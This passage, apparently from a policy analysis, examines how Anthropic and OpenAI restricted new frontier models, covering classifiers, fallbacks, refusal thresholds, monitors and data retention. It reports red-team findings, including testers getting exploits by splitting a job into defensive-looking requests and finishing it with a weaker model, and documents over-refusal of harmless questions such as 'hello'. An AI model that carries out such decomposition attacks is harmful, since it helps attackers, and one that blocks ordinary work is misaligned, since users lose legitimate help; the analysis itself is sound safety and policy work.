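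The evidence that these broad safeguards were ready in June is fairly good but incomplete. Outside testers paid by Anthropic spent over 1,000 hours looking for weaknesses without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. By 12 June, Amazon researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities that it was supposed to leave alone. Anthropic judged that this got past only the safety margin, since several weaker models could find the same flaws.

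How long precise safeguards take to build also depends on how many people work on them and when they start. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards in the month before the launch. If it had done so in April, when it announced Mythos Preview, the June classifiers might have been better. So Anthropic's own earlier decisions were part of the reason that waiting for more precise safeguards would have delayed the release by "weeks or months". This doesn't weaken the case for releasing in June with the safeguards that existed by then, but it matters in judging how the company came to face that choice.

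### Whether a narrower restriction was available

The two inequalities compare one set of restrictions with no release and with no restrictions. They don't compare it with other sets of restrictions, which are what people disagree about in practice. Few of the people who complained about caterpillars wanted Anthropic to withhold the model or let it help people build weapons.

A narrower restriction that removes a share *f′* of the value and leaves an expected harm of *h′* is better than the broad one if the usefulness it restores, (*f* − *f′*)*V*, is greater than the harm it adds, *h′* − *h*. In the invented example, a narrower version that cut the loss from 10% to 4% would restore $0.6 million a day. If it raised the expected harm from $1 million to $1.3 million, the net value would rise from $8 million a day to $8.3 million. If it raised the harm to $2 million, the net value would fall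 to $7.6 million, and the broad version would be better. In both cases the broad version is still much better than waiting, so a developer can show that its restrictions were better than a delay without showing that they were the best restrictions available.

Anthropic's phrase "overly broad" leaves this unclear, because it could mean broader than a precise classifier that did not exist yet or broader than the best classifier the company could have used that day.

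Some evidence points to the latter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch and being downgraded to the weaker model. By the time the article appeared, Fable 5 answered the same question normally. This is only one question, but if Anthropic corrected the error within days, it could presumably have done so before the launch. The article concludes that Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model.

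Another restriction, on help with building advanced language models, gives clearer evidence because Anthropic did choose the narrower option there. At launch, Fable 5 limited this help without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect roughly 0.03% of traffic. In *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, the Hacker News user frb reproduced the company's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its edges, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said an invisible safeguard can be narrower and still be ready quickly.

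Users objected strongly to getting worse answers without being told. Within days Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff", agreed to make the restriction visible and warned that this might cause more false positives. So in this instance the company could have a quick and narrow restriction only by concealing it from customers. If the same is true in cybersecurity and biology, it explains why disclosed restrictions there had to be broad at first, but the company would still have to show how broad they needed to be.

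Developers can also apply stricter restrictions to only some customers. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI judges to be higher risk. This spares most customers the strictest treatment, but it relies on OpenAI recognising risky accounts, and a careful attacker may use a new or stolen account. OpenAI introduced this for Astra nearly three months after Fable 5 came out, so it is weak evidence about what Anthropic could have done in June.

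A company can also offer a less dangerous model with fewer limits, as Anthropic did in July with Claude Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a first check that reads the model's internal activity on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model for judgement. Customers can have Opus 5 scan source code for vulnerabilities, but a request for an exploit still triggers a fallback. Biology questions don't trigger one, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in that field. Some biologists may therefore find it more useful than a stronger model that passes their questions to a weaker one.

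The best defence of starting with broad restrictions, when a company doesn't know where the boundary should be, is that excessive restrictions are the easier mistake to correct. The company can narrow them the next month, and customers will have lost some weeks of use. If the restrictions are too narrow, somebody may already have the instructions for a weapon by the time the company widens them.

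The argument from unequal mistakes is persuasive up to a point, but it sets no limit on how much to block, and would also justify blocking physics and most of programming. Eventually, widening the restrictions further adds very little protection and prevents a lot of work. Blocking "What is protein?" was surely too broad, and blocking a request to alter the shell of a virus probably was not, but the argument doesn't help with the cases in between.

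### Who benefits, who bears the risk, and how large it is

The model subtracts *h* from *V* as if the same people received both. The value goes mainly to customers, and part of it to the developer as revenue, but the harm could fall on anyone. An attack could disable the computers of a hospital that has never bought anything from Anthropic or OpenAI, and whose patients never agreed to accept a small risk so that programmers elsewhere could work faster. A positive total means that the winners gain more than the losers lose, even if nobody compensated the losers or asked them.

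A developer can reply that its model's benefits also spread beyond its customers. When a security team repairs a widely used program, everyone who uses the program is safer, and a new medicine helps patients who have never heard of the model that helped to design it. But these are the benefits that restrictions on cybersecurity and biology are most likely to block. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, OpenAI accepted that limiting Astra's hacking abilities would also stop some legitimate work by organisations trying to repair their systems. Giving vetted defenders a less restricted version recovers some of the lost benefits.

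The size of *h* is harder to estimate, because most of it comes from events that are very unlikely and extremely costly. If early release adds a one-in-a-million chance each day of a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion, that alone makes *h* $1 million a day, the figure in the example. If the added chance is ten in a million, *h* is $10 million a day, which is more than the $9 million daily benefit, so waiting is better. No capability test or search for jailbreaks can distinguish between those two probabilities.

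Anthropic does have some basis for estimating *h*, however. Flagged requests go to Opus 4.8, which was already on sale, so an attacker whose requests the classifiers catch gets nothing he couldn't have got if Anthropic had waited. The extra danger comes from the requests that get through, and only to the extent that the answers provide uplift. This is a good reason to think that *h* is much smaller than *H*, which makes the comparison with an unrestricted release fairly reliable.

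It is less reassuring about the comparison with waiting, which depends on the absolute size of *h*. As with sessions, the share of requests can also be misleading. A classifier may prevent a smaller share of the harm than the share of dangerous requests it stops, because the people most likely to get past it are patient and skilled, and they could do the most damage. Anthropic says that it probably can't rule out universal jailbreaks, and aims to make them take enough time and resources that it can detect them before anyone uses them at scale.

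### Learning from use and withdrawing the model

A developer can also argue that early release helps it learn where the safeguards go wrong, a benefit that the simple model leaves out. Anthropic keeps the traffic on Fable 5 for 30 days, partly to detect new attacks spread over many requests and partly to find false positives. Millions of real questions will reveal errors that a test team wouldn't think of, and a developer that waits gets far fewer of those questions.

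Such lessons could add to the gain in the example by making precise safeguards available sooner. If the safeguards would otherwise take 90 days and early release shortens this to 60, customers recover the blocked tenth of the value a month earlier, which is worth another $30 million.

It's unclear how much Anthropic has learned in this way. It attributes the August update to the rewritten rules and the experts' comments, both of which it could have had without a public launch, and doesn't say how much the public's questions contributed. The restrictions have at least narrowed since June, with the 85% cut in biology fallbacks and, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity by September. But the claim that broad restrictions are temporary has to hold for each kind of customer, and each new model can start the wait again. Anthropic's product page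 for a later version, *Claude Fable 5.2*, still says that many biology and cybersecurity queries go to weaker models. For a laboratory whose queries are still rerouted, a delay of weeks or months is no longer the right comparison for the restrictions.

The developer also argues that it can withdraw a hosted model. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for every user on 12 June, three days after the launch, because a US government order restricted foreigners' access and the company could not reliably check nationality. It restored the model on 1 July with a new classifier, which blocked the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless programming requests. Withdrawal limits the number of days over which *h* can accumulate.

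Being able to withdraw a model is an advantage over publishing the weights, but it works only against harm that the company notices in time. Withdrawal stops an attacker who needs the model for weeks, but it does nothing about an exploit the attacker has already saved or a rival model that someone has already trained on the answers. It therefore helps most against slow misuse that shows up in the developer's records. It helps least against a single answer that is dangerous by itself, which is also the case for which Anthropic most wanted a wide safety margin.

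## How the restrictions work and what they cost legitimate users

Some answers are dangerous even if a customer gets them only once, so Anthropic and OpenAI need safeguards that act before or during an answer. At that point neither company knows how the customer will use the answer, and both sometimes interrupt people doing ordinary work.

### One request to Fable 5

Suppose the engineer who found a flaw in her hospital's records system uses Anthropic's app to ask Fable 5 to write an exploit that proves the flaw exists. Her request goes through Fable 5's classifiers as well as to the model.

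In two papers, Anthropic's researchers describe how they build such classifiers. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started *Constitutional Classifiers* with a written list of permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the permitted side included high-school chemistry and the forbidden side included purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safeguards then produced example requests and answers of both kinds. The researchers used software to translate and reword these examples for variety, then trained two classifiers on them. One checked each request. The other estimated, at every token of the answer, how likely the whole answer was to be harmful, and cut it off if the estimate passed a set threshold. A customer could therefore see only the start of an answer.

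*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaces this pair with a classifier, a small language model that judges an answer together with the request, because some answers look harmless by themselves. Before the classifier runs, a *linear probe* checks all traffic and passes on about 5.5% of it. The probe is a simple formula that uses numbers the main model already computes as it writes, so it needs much less computation than the classifier. For the portion passed on, the final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

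Anthropic describes Fable 5's classifiers as an extension of its earlier ones with extra coverage, so they probably work similarly. Fable 5 answers the engineer's request unless the classifiers flag it, in which case Opus 4.8 answers and the app tells her about the switch.

The classifiers cover three subjects. In cybersecurity, they screen for exploit writing and other stages of an attack, such as scouting a target or moving between machines on a network. In biology and chemistry, they flagged most requests at launch. They also flag attempts at distillation.

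The near-total block on biology was new. On earlier models, Anthropic had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. It said it no longer trusted that narrower block because well-resourced malicious groups might seek help with highly risky research, and because the models had become better at practical scientific work.

Anthropic's figure of less than 5% of sessions includes every fallback, whether or not the user meant harm. Very few customers are malicious, so nearly all of those sessions must come from legitimate users.

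In robustness tests published by Anthropic, Fable 5 made no progress on a set of offensive hacking tasks when testers didn't try to evade the classifiers. An outside partner, which Anthropic doesn't name, also sent single requests for help with planning an attack, developing an exploit or evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner used any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

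Blocking a single request is easier than stopping a determined attacker, who will keep trying. Anthropic therefore had an automated attacker work on short hacking tasks for up to 400 turns, starting again whenever the classifiers blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than the company's earlier public models. Anthropic said it had seen no successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic tasks. However, the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in only a brief test, which suggests that a longer effort might have found one.

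### Refusals, account checks and monitors

A developer can also train the model itself to refuse. OpenAI relies on this more heavily for Astra than it did for earlier models. The refusal rates of 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol measure the effect of this training alone, because OpenAI switched off the classifiers for the test. It sent both models a fixed set of prompts that other AI systems had written to break earlier GPT models. Sol's score is low partly because of how the prompts were chosen, and OpenAI warns that it doesn't represent ordinary traffic. Half the prompts came from an attacking system that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so Astra is less likely to have merely learned to recognise particular attacks.

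The change in biology was larger. On prompts that sought high-risk biological help, Sol refused 5.8% and Astra 97.3%.

Refusal training does not remove a model's underlying ability. OpenAI used a "helpful-only" version of Astra, without the trained refusals, to measure how well it could do the most sensitive biological work. Because the ability remains, developers add classifiers that work separately from the model.

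A developer could instead try to make a model that lacks the dangerous ability, for example by keeping certain material out of its training data or training it to forget that material. But vetted customers would then lose the ability too, and removing hacking skill could weaken the programming skill the developer wants to sell. Neither Fable 5 nor Astra depends on this approach, since the models behind both still write exploits for vetted users.

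OpenAI's classifiers for Astra work in stages, as Anthropic's do. A fast one identifies conversations about biology or cybersecurity, and a slower one compares the answer with a list of threats. In some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors the model's internal activity. If it detects something suspicious, the system stops sending text to the customer while it checks whether the content is harmful. If the content is harmless, the text resumes, and the customer experiences only a delay.

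OpenAI puts accounts it considers higher risk on a stricter setting, which blocks most of the dual-use hacking help that Astra normally gives. Depending on the account's activity, OpenAI may also review the account, suggest that its owner apply for vetted access, or suspend it. Businesses that build Astra into their own products can attach an identifier to each user, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off everyone else.

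The small group of legitimate users that the restrictions hinder probably includes some of the people with the best reasons for asking. A security researcher who looks for flaws every day will have a record of requests much like an attacker's. OpenAI acknowledges this, calling account-level enforcement "a coarse tool in an inherently dual-use domain".

OpenAI's monitor checks Astra's actions and written reasoning for unauthorised behaviour. It can stop a task partway through, for instance if the model starts deleting files that nobody asked it to delete. The monitor runs alongside the task and doesn't approve each step in advance, so some damage can occur before it intervenes.

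If the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, OpenAI's programming product, the customer may be able to review what happened and continue. If it interrupts a task run through the API, the task stops and can't resume. In its announcement of 1 September, OpenAI warned that the system would sometimes slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long-running tasks and work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, but it didn't estimate how often.

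Anthropic has a monitor that doesn't interrupt conversations. According to Business Today, after each answer Claude writes a short assessment, hidden from the customer, of whether the conversation involved something harmful. Anthropic reports that on Fable 5 these assessments pick up 78% of the harmful conversations that a more expensive classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. The assessments only mark conversations for later review, so a false positive doesn't block an answer, though Anthropic may keep the conversation for longer. They can't prevent harm from an answer the customer already has.

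### Where to set the threshold

A classifier scores each exchange, and the developer chooses the score at which it acts. That threshold affects how many malicious sessions the classifier stops and how many harmless ones it stops by mistake. Suppose 100 out of 1,000,000 sessions are malicious. A classifier that catches 95% of them and has a 4% false positive rate stops 95 malicious sessions and about 40,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 420 of the sessions it stops is malicious.

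The developer could set the same classifier to flag less readily or more readily:

| Setting | Malicious sessions stopped | Malicious sessions missed | Harmless sessions interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser (catches 80%, 0.5% false positives) | 80 | 20 | about 5,000 |
| As above (catches 95%, 4% false positives) | 95 | 5 | about 40,000 |
| Stricter (catches 99%, 10% false positives) | 99 | 1 | about 100,000 |

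Stricter settings interrupt more harmless sessions for each additional malicious session they stop. Compared with the original setting, the looser one interrupts about 35,000 fewer harmless sessions and misses 15 more malicious ones, or roughly 2,300 fewer interruptions for each additional malicious session missed. The stricter setting stops only four more malicious sessions than the original and interrupts another 60,000 harmless ones, or 15,000 for each additional malicious session stopped.

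If an average interruption costs the customer $2, stopping one more malicious session costs about $4,700 in the first case and $30,000 in the second. A developer who expects a malicious session to do $10,000 of harm on average should then choose the original setting, while one who expects $1 million of harm should choose the strictest setting.

Falling back to an older model usually inconveniences customers less than refusing, so a developer with a good fallback can justify interrupting more people. But the older model's answers must be harmless enough to give to malicious customers too.

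The harm a missed session could do also depends on the model. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1, which is better at hacking than Fable 5, and accepted that it would keep blocking some harmless requests.

The example treats each malicious session as a single attempt, but an attacker can try again. If every attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker who tried 14 times would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, because a request that fails will often fail again and attackers learn from their failures. Repeated attempts leave a pattern, which is one reason developers also monitor accounts and keep records.

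### Long tasks

Customers increasingly use these models as *agents*, which carry out a task over many steps, such as reading files, running programs and correcting their own mistakes. The safeguards can wrongly flag any step, so longer tasks are more likely to be interrupted. If each step has an independent chance *p* of being wrongly flagged, a harmless task of *n* steps has a 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> chance of being interrupted at least once.

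If *p* is 0.1%, the chance of interruption is 1% for a ten-step task, nearly 10% for a 100-step task, and about 39% for a 500-step task. To reduce the chance for the 500-step task to 5%, the developer would have to cut the false flag rate to about 0.01% per step. A rate that seems negligible in a chat can therefore make the model unreliable for long jobs, where Anthropic says Fable 5 has its largest lead over the company's other models.

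In practice, false flags cluster in certain kinds of task. An agent tidying a spreadsheet may never trigger one, while an agent testing a company's network may trigger them constantly. Suppose one task in fifty has a 5% chance of a false flag at each step and the other tasks have none. The average rate per step is still 0.1%, but only 2% of 500-step tasks get interrupted. Customers who run the flag-prone tasks almost never finish one without interruption. The 39% figure therefore overstates the risk for the average customer and greatly understates it for a customer in a restricted field.

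The damage from one interruption also grows with the length of the task. Someone in a chat can rephrase the question in a few seconds. A business that leaves an agent running overnight through the API may find in the morning that the agent stopped after an hour, and have to work out which of the agent's changes are complete.

### Refusal rates and computing costs

Anthropic's two papers give the most detailed figures on the drawbacks of classifiers. In the first, Sharma and colleagues built a prototype to resist jailbreaks as well as possible. They offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions with a single jailbreak. About 183 active participants spent an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours trying, and nobody succeeded. But the prototype would have refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai website, so the company could not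 have used it in a commercial product.

The researchers then widened the list of permitted content, adjusted the thresholds and trained smaller classifiers. They tested this version only on the topic of chemical weapons. With the classifiers, the system blocked 95% of the automatically generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model alone. The classifiers increased refusals on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing.

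The 0.38-point increase in refusals was measured on 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals. It also depends on the classifiers' narrow scope. With a broader scope that included biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the improved method had a false positive rate of about 1.74%. Sharma and colleagues also found that refusals rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry.

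For the second paper, Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on real customer traffic for a month, ending on 1 January 2026, to see what it would flag. They compared it with three other designs:

| Design | Computing cost, relative to the older pair | Serious vulnerabilities found per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of classifiers | 100% | 0.019 | 0.073% |
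| One classifier for request and answer | 150% | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The paper emphasises that refusals fell from 0.38% in the earlier research to 0.05%. Its own comparison shows a smaller improvement, from 0.073% to 0.05%, and two of the other designs refused slightly less often. The saving in computing is much larger. If the older pair added about as much computing as Sharma and colleagues reported, the final system adds less than 1%. This helps customers indirectly, because the computing used by safeguards leads to higher prices or slower answers. The monitor on Astra's actions uses more computing, an amount OpenAI describes only as "significant".

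The 0.05% refusal rate and the fallbacks in up to 5% of Fable 5 sessions differ partly because the first figure counts single queries and the second counts whole sessions. This explains only some of the gap, since a session would need about 100 queries for a 0.05% rate to produce a 5% chance of a flag, if flags were independent. Most of the rest is probably because the paper's classifiers targeted help with weapons of mass destruction, while Fable 5's blocked most of biology and chemistry and much of cybersecurity. So Anthropic already had a precise classifier for a narrow danger but lacked one that stayed precise across a whole field.

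All these figures, and the one for Fable 5 sessions, come from Anthropic's employees. Outsiders would need access to customers' conversations to check the refusal rates on ordinary traffic, but they can send their own questions to a model and count the refusals.

### Outside tests of excessive refusal

SecureBio tested Astra with a set of questions that *BioTIER* (2026) describes. Some are requests that a model should refuse, and others are harmless. The test counts an answer as a refusal if it avoids the substance of the question, even if the model doesn't openly decline. OpenAI's system card reports that with its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and answered 95.3% of the harmless ones, down from 99%.

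OpenAI's own test of the model without classifiers showed a smaller change in the same direction. Astra answered 97.8% of harmless biology questions, and Sol answered 98.9%. OpenAI found that Astra generally refuses fewer harmless requests than earlier models, but this evidently isn't true in biology.

According to the system card, the public version of Astra completed only 2.4% of cybersecurity tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit, the kind the hospital engineer wants. The version for vetted defenders completed 92%.

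Some of this loss is deliberate, because the engineer's request looks the same as a criminal's. Safeguards also make errors because they react to the wrong features of a request. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) tested 16 combinations of a model and the software that lets it work as an agent, using both routine biology tasks and tasks with a concealed danger. The systems refused a significant share of the routine tasks and failed to recognise many of the concealed threats. Refusals depended more on a request's wording than on its biology, so the systems could refuse a harmless task because of an alarming keyword and miss a hazard inside a protein file.

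This hurts both customers and safety, so the two don't always conflict. Moving a classifier's threshold reduces one kind of error by increasing the other, but a classifier that analyzed the biology more accurately could reduce both. In *BioSecBench-Refusal*, agents that could reason about the biological details sometimes found threats that simpler filters had missed, though such reasoning takes more computing than checking for suspicious words.

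*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that blocking hacking requests by topic is inadequate when the same help can serve attack and defence. It proposes that developers judge each request on several aspects of how it would help attackers and defenders, but it doesn't recommend one policy for everyone. *BioSecBench-Refusal* also concludes that no single pattern of refusals is correct, because people disagree about how much dual-use risk to accept.

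Customers can't compare models by refusal rate alone. A model may have a low rate because it distinguishes harmless work from dangerous work very well, or because it answers nearly everything. *RefusalBench* (2026) argues that refusal rates rank leading models wrongly on biological research.

### Harmless questions in June 2026

Complaints about Fable 5 began within a day of its launch. A *Wall Street Journal* report carried by Mint described a screenshot in which the model would not answer the prompt "Tell me about mitochondria" (the parts of a cell that supply its energy). Other users said they couldn't get it to discuss mathematics or analyse Anthropic's published information about the model.

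After Fable 5 flagged his question about cancer research, Derya Unutmaz said it was refusing everything he sent, including "hello". He suspected that the biology in his chat history was responsible, which would fit a classifier that judges each message together with its context. Claburn (2026), in *It blocked us at 'hello!' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, collected similar reports from customers and noted that such refusals had annoyed security researchers after earlier releases.

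These cases show that the classifiers made some absurd mistakes, but they can't show how often, because people post screenshots of failures and rarely of ordinary answers. The most useful figure for a biologist would be the false positive rate among biologists, which neither the complaints nor Anthropic's average provides.

### Which model answered

With a fallback, a customer can get an answer from a model other than the one they chose. The notice in Anthropic's app should prevent confusion, but a customer who misses it may keep thinking that Fable 5 is answering. They may then blame Fable 5 for a mistake by Opus 4.8, or trust an answer more than they should.

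The problem is greater for people who use the model through other software. Suppose a company gives its staff a research assistant based on Fable 5 and switches on the fallback. Unless its programmers record which model produced each answer and show this to the staff, a single report could contain work from both models without anyone knowing. Researchers who test Fable 5 have to decide how to score fallbacks. If they count them as Fable 5's answers, they measure a combination of two models. If they count them as failures, the score reflects the classifiers as well as the model's ability.

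At launch, Anthropic also limited some help with AI development without telling customers. Until it changed this, a customer who got a poor answer on such a subject couldn't tell whether the model was incapable or the company had restricted it. Willison (2026) welcomed Anthropic's promise to make the limits visible, but said he would rather it had dropped them entirely.

### Data retention

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 traffic also covers Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability. It applies to business customers too, including those who use the models through another company's service. Anthropic says it won't use the data for training or anything unrelated to safety, logs every time an employee views it, and deletes almost all of it after 30 days.

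For some customers, the 30 days of data storage are a greater obstacle than any refusal. A hospital or law firm may have promised that no outside company will store its records, and the storage would break that promise however well Anthropic guards the data. Another customer may not want an additional copy of its data that someone could steal or a court could demand. These customers can't use the model even if the classifiers would never flag their requests.

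In *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, the consultancy Forrester warned business customers about the rule, describing safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" as now "adjacent concepts". In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi gave retention and the broad biology restrictions as reasons not to use Fable 5, but otherwise considered it very clearly the best model.

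In early September, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* that Anthropic had introduced an alternative for businesses, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which combines automated misuse monitoring with zero data retention. This removes the main objection of customers who can't let anyone store their data. It also suggests that the original rule was broader than Anthropic needed in the long run, although the company may not have had the alternative ready in June.

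OpenAI monitors Astra's actions even for customers whose agreements bar it from retaining their data. Because it doesn't retain that data, it can't always explain in detail why the monitor paused or ended a conversation. These customers may therefore lose a long task to a false alarm and have no way to find out what caused it.

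## Whether launch restrictions are relaxed later

Anthropic told customers from the start that Fable 5's restrictions would loosen. In an interview on launch day, Dianne Na Penn told Fortune that the company was already working on improvements to the safeguards. The case for releasing early with broad restrictions depends partly on that promise, and Anthropic has since changed Fable's cybersecurity and biology restrictions at least four times:

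| Date (2026) | Release | Cybersecurity | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns with a new classifier | More harmless requests flagged (no figure) | No change announced |
| 7 August | Update to Fable 5 | No change announced | About 85% fewer fallbacks |
| 1 September | Fable 5.1 | Roughly 60% fewer interventions per session for some users | Same safeguards as Fable 5 |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | About 60% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 | About 40% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

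### The July classifier

The July change tightened the restrictions. Before Fable 5 returned from the suspension caused by the government order, Anthropic trained a classifier to block the technique in the Amazon report, and said the classifier blocked it in over 99% of cases. Anthropic also said the classifier flagged harmless requests more often "during routine coding and debugging tasks", but did not say how much more often. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, repeated the warning without a figure.

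The launch restrictions also hindered programmers with no interest in hacking. Anthropic said the restrictions improved safety only slightly, because weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every other model Anthropic tried could write it too.

Two months later Anthropic allowed much of this kind of work. Any customer may use Fable 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in source code, the text that programmers write. Anthropic still blocks the same search in compiled binaries, the finished programs that computers run, because attackers often have nothing else to search. Anthropic didn't specify in its account of the Amazon report whether the researchers used source code or binaries, so the September change may have only partly reversed the July one.

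The hospital engineer can therefore ask Fable 5.1 to find the flaw in her records system only if the hospital has the source code, not just the finished program from the supplier. Either way, Fable 5.1 still won't write the exploit that would prove the flaw is serious.

### Fewer blocks from August to November

The August update mainly helped people with everyday questions about health and biology, such as what a laboratory result means, and healthcare workers with clinical questions. A biology block also became less of a setback for users, because Anthropic was by then sending flagged biology requests to Opus 5, a newer model than the one it had used in June.

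Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) lists an 85% cut in biology interventions among the improvements in Fable 5.1. But Anthropic's system card for that model describes its biology safeguards as the same ones used for Fable 5, so the 85% figure probably refers to the August cut, not a new one.

In early testing across three of its products, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks overall for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Blocks fell by 60% in cybersecurity and 40% in biology. If these two areas accounted for nearly all the blocks, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were in cybersecurity.

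Multiplying the successive cuts gives a rough estimate of the total change, since Anthropic may have measured different customers or products each time. For every 100 biology fallbacks at launch, about 15 would have remained after August and nine after November. In cybersecurity, 100 interventions would have fallen to 40 with Fable 5.1 and 16 with Fable 5.2, but only for users who got the full 60% cut in September.

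Anthropic has mostly loosened restrictions on requests it never considered dangerous. The main exception is searching source code for flaws. Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing (authorised attacks that check a system's defences), exploit writing and most biology research. Harmless questions, such as those about caterpillars, were handled better after about two months, but a laboratory that designs drugs still had no usable public version after five months. That is longer than the "weeks or months" Anthropic said it would have had to delay the launch to build better safeguards.

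Customers get fewer cybersecurity blocks than before, but each one may mean a larger drop in capability than it did in June. Anthropic still sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, while the model behind Fable has improved. On the Firefox exploit test, which Opus 4.8 usually fails, the success rate rose from 88.4% with Mythos 5 to 98.0% with Mythos 5.1.

While training the model behind Fable 5.2, Anthropic held back gains in some skills that could speed up AI development, including improving the design of language models. Help Net Security reports that the model is roughly level with Opus 5.5 in those areas. Anthropic can't remove this limit by adjusting a classifier, so it would have to train the model further or release another one.

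### Whether the safeguards stayed as strong

A developer can always block fewer requests by letting dangerous ones through, so a drop in blocks counts as progress only if the safeguards still stop attackers. Anthropic's evidence on whether they do varies from one release to the next.

In July the developer cited the 99% figure, which applied to a single technique. It also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". In August it said only that it had checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It did not give the share of dangerous requests that the classifier missed.

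The evidence for Fable 5.1 is much more detailed. Anthropic compared it directly with Fable 5 by running its automated attacker against each model eight times, on tasks such as encrypting a victim's files for ransom or copying data out of a network. Anthropic found the two "comparably robust". However, it also trains its classifiers on attacks from its own automated systems, so the classifiers may resist those attacks better than unfamiliar ones.

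Anthropic also paid outside groups to attack Fable 5.1. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to get exploits for publicly known vulnerabilities and never got a complete one from Fable 5.1 alone. But in ten sessions, its testers got useful material by splitting the job into requests that each looked defensive or educational. In four of those sessions, they produced a working exploit by using a weaker model for the steps that turned the pieces into an attack.

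Anthropic expects that weaker models could do as well without Fable's help. Even so, the result suggests a difficulty with relaxing restrictions, because an attacker trying to build something harmful from harmless pieces can use every harmless kind of request that a developer allows.

Gray Swan, another testing company, used an automated attacker to ask for 100 harmful and 100 dual-use pieces of information. It got useful answers to two of the dual-use requests and none of the harmful ones. A third group, 10a Labs, sent over 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing it could turn into a weapon. Together these tests, which don't cover biology, support Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards stayed about as strong while false positives fell.

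According to Help Net Security, Anthropic says Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. The article reports that the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release, but gives no results from attacks on the safeguards. The largest reported cut in overall blocks therefore has less published support here than the September changes do.

### OpenAI's stricter defaults for GPT-6.2

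OpenAI launched Astra in September and promised to reduce the friction its safeguards caused. Eleven weeks later it released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, with stricter default limits on high-risk cybersecurity requests.

Infobae reports that OpenAI acknowledges the new limits obstruct some legitimate vulnerability research, and that both models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra even on cybersecurity tasks that OpenAI permits. The article doesn't quantify the lost usefulness, but it does give figures for the danger OpenAI was responding to. In OpenAI's test on recent flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine, GPT-6.2 Astra ran its own code in 53.5% of attempts, the lighter Sol in 50.5%, and GPT-6 Astra in 31.5%.

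An outside test showed the increase less clearly. The security firm Irregular found that GPT-6.2 Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems, including one that exposed private data on a popular mobile operating system. But no model solved Irregular's 15 hardest challenges, and thezvi reads the results as showing no improvement over GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI also made the new models refuse more partly to make up for their weaker resistance to jailbreaks. In the system card, which thezvi quotes, the company says it adjusted "refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after observing regressions in jailbreak resistance". In early tests, then, the new models were easier to jailbreak than GPT-6 Astra, and customers lost some permitted help partly because of this weakness.

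For people doing legitimate security work, the default model became more restrictive with the next flagship release, and OpenAI limited the version with fewer refusals to a smaller approved group at launch. OpenAI may still have reduced other interruptions since September, such as false alarms from the system that monitors Astra's actions.

Anthropic and OpenAI moved in opposite directions within about a week, although both had just released a stronger model. Their starting points may explain part of the difference. Anthropic began with a very wide safety margin, so it could remove many blocks before allowing requests that worried it. OpenAI had given ordinary Astra users more help with dual-use hacking, so it had more to restrict.

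### Better classifiers and more dangerous mistakes

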